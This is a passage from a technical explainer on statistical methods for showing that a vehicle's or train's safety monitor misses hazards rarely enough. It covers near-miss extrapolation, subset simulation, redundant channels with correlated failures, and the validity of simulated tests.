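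If the tests find no misses, the first two terms of the defensive-mixture formula are zero and the last is about 8.6W/n at 95 percent confidence. That is almost three times the rule of three's bound of 3W/n, so 3W/n is the better choice for testers who expect no misses.

The same weights apply to existing tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes that developers often have a collection of test cases that does not follow the operational profile. It proposes sorting the cases into classes and weighting each class by its share in operation divided by its share in the collection. The width of its confidence interval for planning is proportional to the square root of the observed failure rate, so the width would be zero if no test failed. For a collection without failures, the bound again depends on the class with the largest weight. If a class occurs in operation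 but not in the collection, its weight is infinite and the bound cannot be lower than that class's share in operation.

Detecting 30,000 difficult hazards without a miss is stronger evidence than detecting 30,000 ordinary ones only if testers can say how much easier the ordinary ones are. If they know only that the monitor is no more likely to miss a hazard by day than at night, the two probabilities could be equal. In that worst case, the test with half of its hazards at night still needs 29,956 hazards. If they can show that the monitor is at most a hundredth as likely to miss a hazard by day as at night, about 1,200 are enough. They need separate evidence for that factor of a hundred, because a test record without misses gives no information about how misses divide between day and night.

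## Can near misses show the rate of misses not yet seen?

The zero-failure bound counts every caught hazard equally. It makes no distinction between a pedestrian that a braking monitor noticed with half the street to spare and one it noticed with a metre to spare, although the second case is much more informative about how the monitor might miss. Two methods use this difference. *Subset simulation* steers a simulator in stages towards later and later alarms. *Extreme value theory* takes the recorded alarms that left the least time to spare, which may come from real roads, and extends their distribution to the point where an alarm would come too late.

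### Measuring how close a monitor came

Both methods need a *margin*, a number that measures how near each event came to a miss. Time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, can mislead as a margin because it can be the same for two cars that need to brake at different rates. A car closing at 5 metres per second on an object 10 metres away is two seconds from impact, and so is a car closing at 20 metres per second on an object 40 metres away. The required deceleration is v²/2d, where v is the closing speed and d is the distance, so the first car has to brake at 1.25 metres per second squared and the second at 5.

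A better margin for the braking monitor is the braking needed when it triggers, divided by the hardest braking the car can manage. At 0.3 the car stops easily, at 1 it only just stops, and anything above 1 is a miss. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, calls this ratio the brake threat number. He found that extreme value theory gave the most credible collision estimates with margins like this one, which relate to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable. But in his simulations of cars cutting in, a version of the ratio that assumed constant acceleration counted four times as many failures as one calculated afterwards from the cars' actual motion.

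### Subset simulation

Suppose the monitor misses 1 hazard in 1 million. Subset simulation breaks this probability into factors that are easy to measure:

1/1,000,000 = (1/10)⁶

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) explains the procedure, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed for buildings and bridges in earthquakes. The testers simulate 1,000 hazards from the operational profile, rank them by margin and keep the worst 100. If all 100 lie above 0.45, about one hazard in ten is above that level.

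Next they need 1,000 hazards from the part of the profile above 0.45. They already have 100, and create the other 900 by making small random changes to those, such as slightly more speed or less distance. They always accept a change to a more common value, and accept a change to a rarer one with a probability equal to the rarer value's frequency divided by the more common value's. If the changed hazard is still above 0.45, they add it to the sample. Otherwise they count the previous hazard again. This rule keeps the hazards in the proportions in which they occur in operation, so the results don't need weighting as they do in importance sampling.

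The worst 100 of the new sample set the next threshold, and the process repeats. In the sixth step the threshold reaches 1, and the hazards beyond it are misses.

Each step estimates a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 runs, with a relative error of √(0.9/100), or 9.5 percent. If the steps are independent, their squared errors add up, and the total is

√6 × 9.5 percent = 23 percent

Plain simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. Subset simulation needs 5,500, because each step after the first reuses 100 hazards. The saving is smaller for the braking monitor's actual limit of 1 in 10,000, where subset simulation needs 3,700 runs in four steps and plain simulation would need about 280,000.

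### Why the real error is larger

The 23 percent error assumes independent runs, but each new hazard is a variation on an earlier one. If this correlation made the 1,000 runs in each of the last five steps only as informative as 333 independent runs, the error would rise to 38 percent. The steps also depend on each other, since each starts from the survivors of the last. In the worst case, their errors are all in the same direction, and six errors of 9.5 percent add up to 57 percent even with no correlation within steps.

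Zuev's example has a true probability of about 1 in 10 billion. With 9,100 runs he estimated it at 1.58 in 10 billion, whereas plain simulation with that many runs would almost certainly have found nothing. His estimate is about 58 percent too high, nearly twice the 30 percent error expected from ten independent steps, though a single result could be chance.

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, repeated a standard example 500 times and found that the estimates were skewed but their logarithms were roughly normally distributed. An interval that extends a fixed number of standard deviations either side of the estimate is therefore unreliable, and he recommends calculating the interval on the logarithms instead.

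The thresholds cause another problem. The testers place each one so that exactly 100 of 1,000 runs lie beyond it, so the estimate for the step is always 0.1, and sampling error affects the position of the threshold instead. If the sample contains too many late alarms, the threshold is set too high, and the true share beyond it might be 0.09. This can also bias the result. The bias shrinks as the samples grow, but Breitung warns that it could build up from step to step.

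*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) handles these moving thresholds with Ville's inequality, which also underlies the confidence sequences described earlier. It applies the inequality to the running estimate divided by the true probability of getting that far. If no step overestimates on average, the chance that the estimate ever reaches 20 times the true probability is at most 5 percent, wherever the testers stop.

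An assessor needs protection against estimates that are too low, which this guarantee does not provide. If the estimate is 1 in 1 million, the guarantee implies that the true probability is at least 1 in 20 million, but it sets no upper limit.

Wang and colleagues also replace the hand-made margin with a learned one, which scores how closely an input resembles known failures. They tested it on an image classifier that misread 0.40 percent of slightly altered handwritten digits. Conventional subset simulation estimated the rate at 0.96 percent, 2.4 times too high, which they attribute to a badly set threshold. The learned margins gave an estimate of 0.40 percent. But they were trained on labelled failures, which the makers of a monitor with no known misses don't have.

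### When the margin leads the search astray

Breitung shows that the estimate can depend heavily on how the margin is defined. In his example, a system fails if one disturbance is more than 5 standard deviations above its average or another is more than 4 below. The second kind of failure is far more common, and the total probability is 3.17 in 100,000. Subset simulation estimates this correctly when the margin is the distance to the nearer limit. Breitung then changed the margin for the second disturbance so that it stayed almost flat until close to failure. The same situations still counted as failures, but the runs now moved towards the first limit, and the estimate fell to 2.87 in 10 million, 110 times too low.

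In another example with four equally likely failure regions, only 9 of 50 searches found all four. Breitung expects searches that miss some regions to underestimate the failure probability, but here they probably don't, because the regions are mirror images and runs advance towards failure at the same rate in each. When the regions differ, the search can easily follow the wrong one.

Results on a driving function were better. Åsljung applied subset simulation to an adaptive cruise control facing cars that cut in, and every margin he tried gave an estimate fairly close to the actual failure rate. He suggests this is because the method uses only the order of the runs, so a margin with a distorted scale still selects the same hazards. Extreme value theory also uses the distances between runs, which makes it more sensitive to the choice of margin.

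### Extending the tail

Subset simulation requires a simulator that testers can steer, so it can't be used on recorded drives. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that picking out near misses does not by itself show how likely a crash is. An older approach assumed a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes. Extreme value theory instead uses how quickly near misses become rarer as they become more severe.

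Let X be the braking monitor's margin and u a threshold well below 1. For a wide range of distributions, the values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow the *generalised Pareto* formula:

P(X > x, given X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly the tail thins out, and the shape ξ sets how that rate changes further out. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), which falls by the same factor each time x increases by a fixed amount. If ξ is positive, extreme values are more common than when ξ is zero. If ξ is negative, no value can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

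Analysts usually fit σ and ξ by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the pair that makes the recorded values most probable. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits them this way to the time to collision, with its sign reversed so that larger values mean more danger and zero means a crash.

Suppose the braking monitor has caught 3,000 hazards without a miss, and in 150 of them, or 5 percent, the margin was above 0.5. The best fit has a σ of 0.06 and a ξ of zero. The estimated miss probability is then

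0.05 × e^(−0.5/0.06) = 0.000012

or 1 in 83,000. The shape makes an enormous difference to this figure, as the same calculation shows for other values of ξ:

| Shape ξ, with σ at 0.06 | Estimated miss probability |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | zero, because the tail stops at 0.8 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 0 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 8,600 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 2,700 |

With 150 values, the standard error of ξ is about 1/√150, or 0.08, so the data determine ξ only to within about 0.16 either way. Part of this uncertainty cancels out because a fit with a higher ξ usually has a lower σ. With both effects included, the 95 percent upper limit on the miss probability is about 1 in 6,000. That is six times lower than the 1 in 1,000 from the zero-failure bound on the same 3,000 hazards, but 14 times higher than the estimate of 1 in 83,000, so quoting the estimate alone greatly overstates what the data support.

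The fit also depends on the threshold u. The formula is only an approximation, and ordinary alarms distort the fit if u is too low. Setting u too high leaves little data. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would leave about 28 of the 150 values and more than double the standard error of ξ. Analysts usually plot the fitted ξ against the threshold and choose the lowest threshold beyond which ξ stays roughly constant. Åsljung notes that this choice often relies on experience. He tested three automatic rules, and all three gave plausible thresholds.

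### Checking the estimates against crashes

Åsljung and his colleagues tried the method on 250,000 kilometres of human driving and compared the result with crash statistics. Counting crashes over that distance would have shown very little, because at the American rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, an average driver would have about a 40 percent chance of a reported crash. The near-miss estimate was credible, but the model fitted the data in two ways that led to different conclusions. A fit to only the few most extreme events made the drivers look significantly safer than average.

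Åsljung considers this plausible because the drivers were trained test drivers. That may be right, but crash statistics for ordinary drivers can't confirm it. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the method's order of magnitude than for the accuracy of either fit.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) made a different check, using sensor data from Waymo's cars. It fitted the model to part of the data and compared its predictions with the near misses in the rest. The model predicted too many severe near misses and too few mild ones. Overpredicting severe near misses is cautious, but it suggests that the fitted tail had the wrong shape, and crashes lie even further out in that tail.

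In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing for driver assistance and automated driving. They rated extreme value analysis highly for its clear mathematical effect on the test distance, but rated its validity from poor to good, depending on the application. They concluded that none of the methods they found could fully replace road tests.

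### Misses that give no warning

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states that extreme value theory assumes the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. For a safety monitor, this means that misses must be more extreme versions of late alarms. That is plausible when fog or darkness delays detection, since thicker fog delays it further, but false when the monitor can't recognise some kind of object at all.

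Suppose the monitor in the example never recognises one type of lorry, which makes up 1 in 5,000 hazards. A test of 3,000 hazards has a 55 percent chance of containing no such lorry. If it contains none, the late alarms all come from pedestrians at night and similar cases, and the fit still gives a miss probability of 1 in 83,000, with an upper limit of 1 in 6,000. The true probability is about 1 in 4,700, which is above that limit. The zero-failure bound of 1 in 1,000 remains correct, because it does not depend on why a monitor misses.

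Subset simulation has the same weakness. There is an 82 percent chance that its first 1,000 hazards include no such lorry, and making small changes to a hazard such as a pedestrian at night will not produce one.

Near misses reduce the amount of testing needed only if other evidence rules out sudden misses. If an assessor instead bounds the two kinds of miss separately, using the fitted tail for gradual misses and the rule of three for sudden ones, the combined bound is no better than the ordinary one, because the rule of three alone gives 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 hazards. An analysis of the design might rule out sudden misses for a simple rule that compares distance with speed, but this is much harder for a camera-based monitor.

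A different margin may help, and Åsljung recommends one that registers closeness to failure for every cause. Many detectors score each object and report it only if the score exceeds a limit. If the monitor recognises a lorry early but with a score just above the limit, the braking margin looks comfortable while the score shows a near miss. Testers who record both would notice more kinds of weakness, though still only for objects that appear in the test.

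Near misses are more dependable as evidence that something is wrong. Åsljung proposes monitoring a fleet after release and stopping it if the extrapolated collision rate is too high. In his simulations, this stopped unsafe driving functions much sooner than waiting for collisions did. An operator of the braking monitor could do the same with late alarms, but would still need to look separately for hazards that triggered no alarm.

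## Can two channels be tested separately and their miss probabilities multiplied?

If one detector never recognises a certain type of lorry, a second detector might still raise the alarm. Suppose the braking monitor has two *channels*, detectors that watch for the same hazards, and the car brakes when either of them triggers. If each channel misses 1 hazard in 100 and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same hazard is

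1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

which just meets the requirement. It takes only 368 hazards without a miss to show, at 97.5 percent confidence, that a channel misses at most 1 in 100. The permitted errors of the two bounds add up to 5 percent, so their product has 95 percent confidence. Both channels can watch the same 368 hazards, whereas a single monitor needs 29,956. With three channels, each could miss 1 hazard in 22, and 87 hazards would be enough.

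### What dependence does to the product

Let p be the miss probability of each channel and r the correlation between the two channels' misses. The correlation is the joint miss probability minus p², divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

probability that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The second term contains p rather than p², so even a small r can make it much larger than the first. For the braking monitor:

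| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 100 | Miss probability each channel would need | Hazards without a miss, per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 368 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 161 | 594 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 917 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,720 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 198 | 1 in 5,000 | 18,400 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 36,900 |

When r is 0.1, the joint miss probability is 11 times the permitted value, because the second channel misses 11 percent of the hazards the first misses. Better channels could make up for this, but the last two columns apply only if the testers know r.

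Misses can be correlated even when separate teams build the channels. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that this happens because some hazards are difficult for any design. Suppose 1 hazard in 20 is difficult, and each channel misses a fifth of the difficult ones and none of the others. Each channel then misses 1 hazard in 100 overall. Even if the channels fail independently on any given difficult hazard, both miss 1/5 × 1/5 of the difficult ones. That is 1 hazard in 500 overall, 20 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Experiments with several programs written for the same task have also shown that failures can't be assumed to be independent.

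For more than two channels, a single value of r does not determine the joint miss probability. Betschinske and colleagues describe two models for redundant sensors. The binomial model treats their errors as independent. The beta-binomial model treats each hazard as a cluster, so a difficult hazard is difficult for every channel. For two channels, it gives the formula above. For three channels that each miss 1 hazard in 100, the binomial model gives a joint miss probability of 1 in 1 million, while the beta-binomial model with r at 0.1 gives about 1 in 4,800. Adding the third channel reduces joint misses by a factor of about five under the beta-binomial model, compared with 100 under the binomial model.

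Betschinske and colleagues rate redundancy well because its effect on the amount of testing is mathematically clear, but they warn that an overlooked weakness shared by both channels could invalidate the result. Looking for such weaknesses requires access to the system's internals. They also think a fully independent second channel is usually neither affordable nor desirable for a function as complex as automatic emergency braking, so in most cases the method applies only to parts of such a system.

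### Why independence is expensive to show

Testers can avoid assuming independence by running both channels on the same hazards and counting those that both miss. But this tests the pair as a single monitor, so the zero-failure bound again requires 29,956 hazards, this time without a joint miss.

Splitting the calculation into two factors doesn't avoid the need for a large test. The joint miss probability is the first channel's miss probability multiplied by the probability that the second channel misses a hazard *that the first has missed*. A test on 368 hazards can bound the first factor. To bound the second, the testers need 368 hazards that the first channel missed. If it misses 1 in 100, they have to test it on about 36,800 hazards to collect that many.

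Measuring the correlation is no cheaper, as Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from n hazards has a standard error of about 1/√n. To show with 95 percent confidence that r is no larger than p, the testers need 1.645/√n to be at most p, which gives

n ≈ 2.7 / p²

The target for the pair is p², so this is almost the same number of hazards as a direct test needs, which is 3 divided by the target. For the braking monitor, it is about 27,000 hazards. Even after a test of that size, r could be as high as 0.01, which would double the joint miss probability. The formula is also only rough here, because the test would contain about three joint misses.

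The short test can't help, because 368 hazards without a miss give no information about r.

### Redundant perception in automated driving

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled camera frames it would take to show that a car's perception is safe enough. They started from German traffic in 2019, with at least 250 million kilometres driven per death. In their most favourable case, the car has to be ten times safer than human drivers, perception errors may account for half of the permitted deaths, and one frame every ten metres is enough:

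| System | Frames, most favourable case | Frames, least favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Two independent subsystems | 52 million | 99 billion |
| Three independent subsystems | 1.5 million | 1.95 billion |
| Two subsystems with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | 494 trillion |
| Three subsystems with correlations of 0.01 | 5 billion | 94 trillion |

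At their lowest price of 0.775 euros per frame, labelling the data for a single system would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Two independent subsystems would reduce the cost to about 40 million euros, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to about 29 billion. Dependence raises the cost far more here than for the braking monitor because the target is much stricter. Two subsystems keep most of the saving only if their correlation r is about as small as the miss probability of one subsystem, which here is roughly 1 in 70,000 per kilometre.

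They then measured the correlation between the errors of real neural networks, though only on simple tasks. Two networks trained to recognise handwritten letters on the same images had a correlation of 0.71. Different architectures or starting values made almost no difference, but separate training images lowered the correlation to about 0.58. For small colour photographs, separate training images lowered it from about 0.74 to 0.65. If two braking channels each missed 1 hazard in 100 and their errors had a correlation of 0.58, both would miss the same hazard in about 1 case in 171.

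The correlation was close to 1 among the images on which the networks' confidence was highest. Some of these errors may have come from wrongly labeled images, which would count against both networks at once. If the rest were real errors, they are a problem for any design that relies on a channel to signal its own uncertainty.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation by penalising two networks during training for making the same mistake. A strong penalty brought it below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 percent. A mild penalty lowered it to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the combined answer by almost one percentage point. Using different inputs worked better. Giving five networks views of three-dimensional digits from different angles produced an average correlation of about 0.25 without any penalty. But even the lowest correlations they measured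 would reduce the amount of test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

These networks got 8 to 34 percent of their images wrong, and correlations between such common errors may differ from those between rare misses. A camera and a radar also differ from each other much more than two views of the same digit do. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the value of r in a real car, but good evidence that separate development alone does not bring r close to zero.

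### A train obstacle detector with six channels

Gleirscher and colleagues base their assessment of the freight train detector on exactly this kind of multiplication. The detector has three modules with two camera channels each. In each module, one channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear, so an obstacle goes unreported only if all six channels miss it. (The price is false alarms, since any one of the six can stop the train.)

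They assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles. If the channels are independent, a module misses 0.04² = 0.0016, and all three modules miss 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion. With two obstacles or degraded images a day, that gives

2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ misses per hour

which is about 290 times better than the proposed limit of one in 10 million hours. (The rate they state for a single module, 6 in 100,000 hours, does not follow from the same inputs, which give about 13. The final figure is unaffected.)

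They propose a test for whether a channel overlooks some kind of obstacle entirely, based on the *coupon collector's problem*. The problem is to find how many random draws it takes to collect at least one coupon of every kind. With ten equally common kinds, it takes 29 draws on average. For the neural network, they use mathematical analysis to sort the images it recognises as obstacles into classes. The testers then draw random obstacle images from a large collection until every class has appeared. Next, they suppose that there is one more kind of obstacle, which the network does not recognise, and calculate how many draws would include it with a stated high probability. If it never appears in that many draws, they conclude with the same level of confidence that the list of classes is complete.

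The test helps check that the images cover every known class, but it does not reduce the number of images needed to rule out an unknown one. If an unknown class makes up a share u of obstacles, the chance that n independent draws contain none of it is (1 − u)ⁿ, the same expression as in the zero-failure bound. At 95 percent confidence, 74 images are enough to show that u is below 4 percent, but showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 again takes 29,956. The low hazard rate therefore has to come from multiplying the channels' miss probabilities.

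Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence for the two channels within a module. An algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's result, and a chi-square test, a standard check for association, compares the two sets of pixels over many images. If the test detects a dependence, the developers retrain or redesign the network. If it doesn't, they treat the channels' misses as independent.

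This conclusion doesn't follow, because the test compares the pixels the channels rely on, not their misses. Two channels could rely on different parts of an image and still both miss a grey object against grey ballast. Two good channels would presumably both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, and so fail the test. A chi-square test also can't prove independence, since there may be too little data to detect a weak dependence.

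The independence of the three modules is an assumption. They are to have different training and image software, but in the basic design all use cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues argue that the sensors can detect fog, snow or sandstorms in their own images and stop the train. This deals with conditions that visibly degrade the image, but not with an obstacle that looks like part of the track in a clear image.

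Under the limit of one miss in 10 million hours, the detector can miss about 1 obstacle in 830,000. If a single cause makes all six channels miss more often than that, the detector fails the requirement, however rarely the channels miss otherwise. Ruling this out by testing would take 2.5 million obstacles without a miss, as many as a direct test of the whole detector. **The calculation shows what the detector could achieve if its six channels were independent, but it doesn't show that they are.** Gleirscher and colleagues present the result as conditional on certain assumptions, and suggest adding radar and laser sensors, which would make shared causes of misses less likely.

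### Better limits from separate tests

When there are good grounds for independence, testers can get a tighter bound than they would by multiplying two separate bounds. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two components that must both work. One has passed all six of its tests and the other all eight. Multiplying separate limits gives 90 percent confidence that the system works at least 42 percent of the time. A joint calculation from the same data raises that limit to 68 percent.

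The joint calculation, which goes back to Robert Buehler in 1957, ranks all possible test results from worst to best before the test. It then considers every combination of component reliabilities that would give a more than 10 percent chance of a result at least as good as the observed one. The limit is the lowest system reliability among these combinations.

Finding that lowest value requires a search, and stopping the search too early gives a limit that is too high. In Li's example, if a program returned 0.7225, a plausible value but not the lowest, the real confidence could be 89 percent or less. Li's method divides the possible reliabilities into boxes and raises the reported limit only after ruling out whole boxes, so stopping early gives a lower, more cautious limit.

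Li's worked examples are a single component and three systems whose parts must all work, but the same principle applies to two redundant channels. If the ranking puts "no misses in either channel" alone at the top, that result has probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ(1 − p₂)ⁿ. For the braking monitor, 150 hazards per channel would then be enough, compared with 368 before. But Li's examples rank results by the estimated reliability of the system, and under that ranking the pair would get a perfect score if one channel had no misses, however many hazards the other missed. The limit for the pair would then be 3/n, no better than for one channel.

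The theory allows for dependent components, but the data must include information about the dependence, which separate tests don't provide. Without it, testers can conclude only that both channels miss the same hazard no more often than the better channel misses a hazard, so they still have to test a single channel on about 30,000 hazards.

### A second channel that may contain no fault

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two small numbers without assuming that the channels fail independently. Channel A is complex and will sometimes miss a hazard. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no fault at all that could cause a miss, in which case they call it *perfect*. Their bound is

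P(both miss) ≤ P(A misses) × P(B is not perfect)

The second factor is not B's miss probability. It is the probability that B contains any fault that could ever cause a miss.

The proof has two cases. If B is perfect, it catches every hazard, so the pair never misses. If B is imperfect, the bound uses the worst case, in which B misses every hazard that A misses. The pair can therefore miss only when A misses and B is imperfect.

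Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, use two urns to explain why these two events are independent once their probabilities are known. One urn contains all the hazards that could occur, and the other contains all the programs that the developers of B might have written. Drawing a difficult hazard from the first urn does not affect which program is drawn from the second. By contrast, "A misses this hazard" and "B misses this hazard" both depend on the same draw from the first urn.

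The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, where the accepted limit for the primary system was 1 failure in 1,000 demands. If assessors gave the much simpler secondary system a 1 percent chance of having a design fault, the bound for the pair would be 1 failure in 100,000 demands.

For the braking monitor, channel A could be a camera system that misses at most 1 hazard in 1,000, and channel B a simple rule with a 10 percent chance of being imperfect. The bound for the pair is then 1 in 10,000. Showing that A meets its 1 in 1,000 bound with 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 hazards, a tenth of the number needed to test the pair directly. The remaining factor of ten in the bound comes from the judgement about B, which needs the same kind of justification as any prior confidence.

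The result is also an average over the two possible states of B. There is a 90 percent chance that this pair never misses, and a 10 percent chance that it misses up to 1 hazard in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. An assessor who wants 95 percent confidence that the pair meets the limit would need the chance of a fault in B to be below 5 percent.

In practice, assessors know neither probability exactly, and their uncertainties about the two may be linked. Suppose they think the task is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, A misses 2 hazards in 10,000 and B has a 2 percent chance of a fault. If it is hard, the figures are 18 in 10,000 and 18 percent. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 10 percent, and multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000, but the average of the products is 1.64 in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby show that under plausible assumptions three estimates are enough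 for a cautious bound. The bound in a 2013 follow-up by Littlewood and Povyakalo requires only separate beliefs about A and B, but it is more pessimistic.

Tests alone do little to show that B is perfect. In the worst case, as Zhao and colleagues report, even an endless run without failures doesn't raise confidence in perfection, because B might have a fault that almost never shows. They therefore propose a weaker claim, that B is *quasi-perfect*, with a miss probability below some tiny value ε. If q is the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

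P(both miss) ≤ ε(1 − q) + P(A misses) × q

With ε at 1 in 100,000 and q at 9 percent, the braking monitor still meets its limit. But demonstrating that ε by testing B would take about 300,000 hazards without a miss, so most of the evidence has to come from analysing its design. Littlewood and Rushby have in mind a formal specification, a proof that the program meets it, and good reasons to believe that the specification covers every dangerous failure. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* mentions that such evidence can also be used to estimate the chance that a single system will run for its whole life without failure.

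The whole channel has to be perfect, including its sensors. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data. That software had no backup with a different design. A rule that compares distance with speed may be simple enough to prove correct, but if it gets its distances from channel A's camera software, it will miss every object that the software fails to detect. Channel B would need its own sensor, such as a radar, and assessors would have to believe that this sensor detects every kind of hazard on the road.

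## When do simulated or recorded tests count as evidence about real operation?

Testers rarely have 30,000 real hazards, so they mostly use simulated or recorded ones to test a monitor. Any bound they calculate on the miss rate holds for the distribution those hazards came from, which may differ from the distribution of hazards on the road.

Recordings contain real images, but they reflect the roads, season and main controller of the original drives. Testers can choose all of these in a simulator, though its images and physics are approximations.

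### What a mismatch costs

Let P be the distribution of hazards on the road and Q their distribution in the test. The *total variation distance* between them, as *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) defines it, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. "The monitor misses the hazard" is one such event, so

real miss probability ≤ tested miss probability + distance between P and Q

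*Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) calculates the distance by adding up P(x) − Q(x) over every x that is more common under P than under Q. If 1 percent of the braking monitor's hazards occur at night in the test and 2 percent on the road, the distance is 0.01. A bound of 1 in 10,000 on the miss rate in the test then becomes a bound of 1.01 percent on the road, about 100 times the limit.

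A target of 1 in 10,000 therefore leaves almost no room for mismatch. If the testers allow half of it for misses in the test and half for the distance, they need about 59,900 simulated hazards without a miss and evidence that the distance is at most 1 in 20,000. That evidence is harder to get than the original bound. The simulator might lack a kind of hazard that makes up 1 in 20,000 of those on the road, and the testers would need about 59,900 real hazards for a 95 percent chance of meeting one, while a direct road test of the monitor needs only 29,956.

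Small mismatches also add up. If a simulator draws weather, road surface and traffic independently, and each differs from reality by 1 in 20,000, the total distance could be as high as 3 in 20,000, which is above the limit.

The additive bound is so high because it allows for the extra 1 percent of night-time hazards to consist entirely of misses. That can't happen if night-time hazards in the test resemble those on the road, because the monitor would have missed many of them in the test too. If no hazard is more than W times as common on the road as in the test (W is the largest weight in importance sampling), then

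real miss probability ≤ W × tested miss probability

Neither bound is always the better one. With a tested bound of 1 in 10,000:

| Mismatch | Additive bound | Multiplicative bound |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time hazards are 1 percent in the test, 2 percent on the road | 1 in 99 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The test lacks a kind of lorry that makes up 1 in 5,000 road hazards | 1 in 3,300 | none |
| The test lacks a kind of lorry that makes up 1 in 1 million road hazards | 1 in 9,900 | none |

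Testers can combine W and u by applying W to the hazards the test covers and adding u, the share of hazards it leaves out. If W is 2 and u is 1 in 50,000, the braking monitor needs about 74,900 hazards without a miss. Testers still have to justify u with something other than the simulator.

Both bounds also require the simulated hazard to look the same to the monitor as the real one. If some detail distinguishes every rendered image from every photograph, the distance between the two sets of images reaches its maximum of 1, and neither bound limits anything. A monitor that receives only a distance and a speed avoids this problem, because a simulator can produce exactly the numbers that occur on the road. For a camera-based monitor, testers have to compare results instead of images.

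### Scenario-based testing

Vehicle makers often use scenario-based testing, in which they choose difficult situations and stage them in a simulator or on a test track. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that it lacks the statistical basis a safety claim needs.

One difficulty is deciding when to stop testing. Testers may stop once they have covered a chosen set of combinations of speed, distance and weather, but this does not measure the remaining risk, whether they chose to raise speed in steps of 1 or 10 metres per second. To estimate that risk, they need the failure probability within each class of scenario, weighted by that class's share of operation.

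Finding many faults doesn't make a test good evidence about real operation either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those may improve safety less than fixing one fault that often causes failures.

Neither staged scenarios nor random tests are better in general, as a simple model shows. The model has a single fault, which the developers fix completely once a test reveals it. Suppose the fault makes the braking monitor miss 1 hazard in 10,000, and the testers can run 10,000 tests. If they draw the tests at random from the operational profile, they have a 37 percent chance of overlooking the fault. They could instead sort hazards into 100 classes and test each class 100 times. If the fault affects a tenth of the hazards in a class that makes up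 0.1 percent of the total, they will almost certainly find it. If it lies in a class that makes up 20 percent, they will overlook it 95 percent of the time, because that class now gets 100 tests instead of about 2,000.

### Comparing a simulator with the road

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one, and notes that researchers also use terms such as fidelity, realism and validity, often inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues propose a definition suited to statistics, in which a simulator has enough *risk estimation fidelity* if the failure rates estimated from simulation and from the road differ by less than a chosen tolerance, at a chosen confidence level.

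The difference between the two estimates has three parts: sampling error in the simulator, sampling error on the road, and the simulator's own bias. More tests reduce the first two, but only a better simulator reduces the third. Their invented example counts near misses, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a required confidence of 95 percent:

| Scenarios | Near misses | Estimated rate | Confidence that the gap is within 2 points |
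|---|---|---|---|
| 500 on the road | 17 | 3.4% | |
| 2,000 simulated | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| 4,000 simulated | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| 2,000 in an improved simulator | 58 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes, and 50,000 further runs give a 95 percent interval of 2.69 to 2.98 percent for the simulator's own rate. The road data alone are compatible with rates from about 2 to 5.4 percent, and simulation can't narrow that range without an argument that the simulator is accurate.

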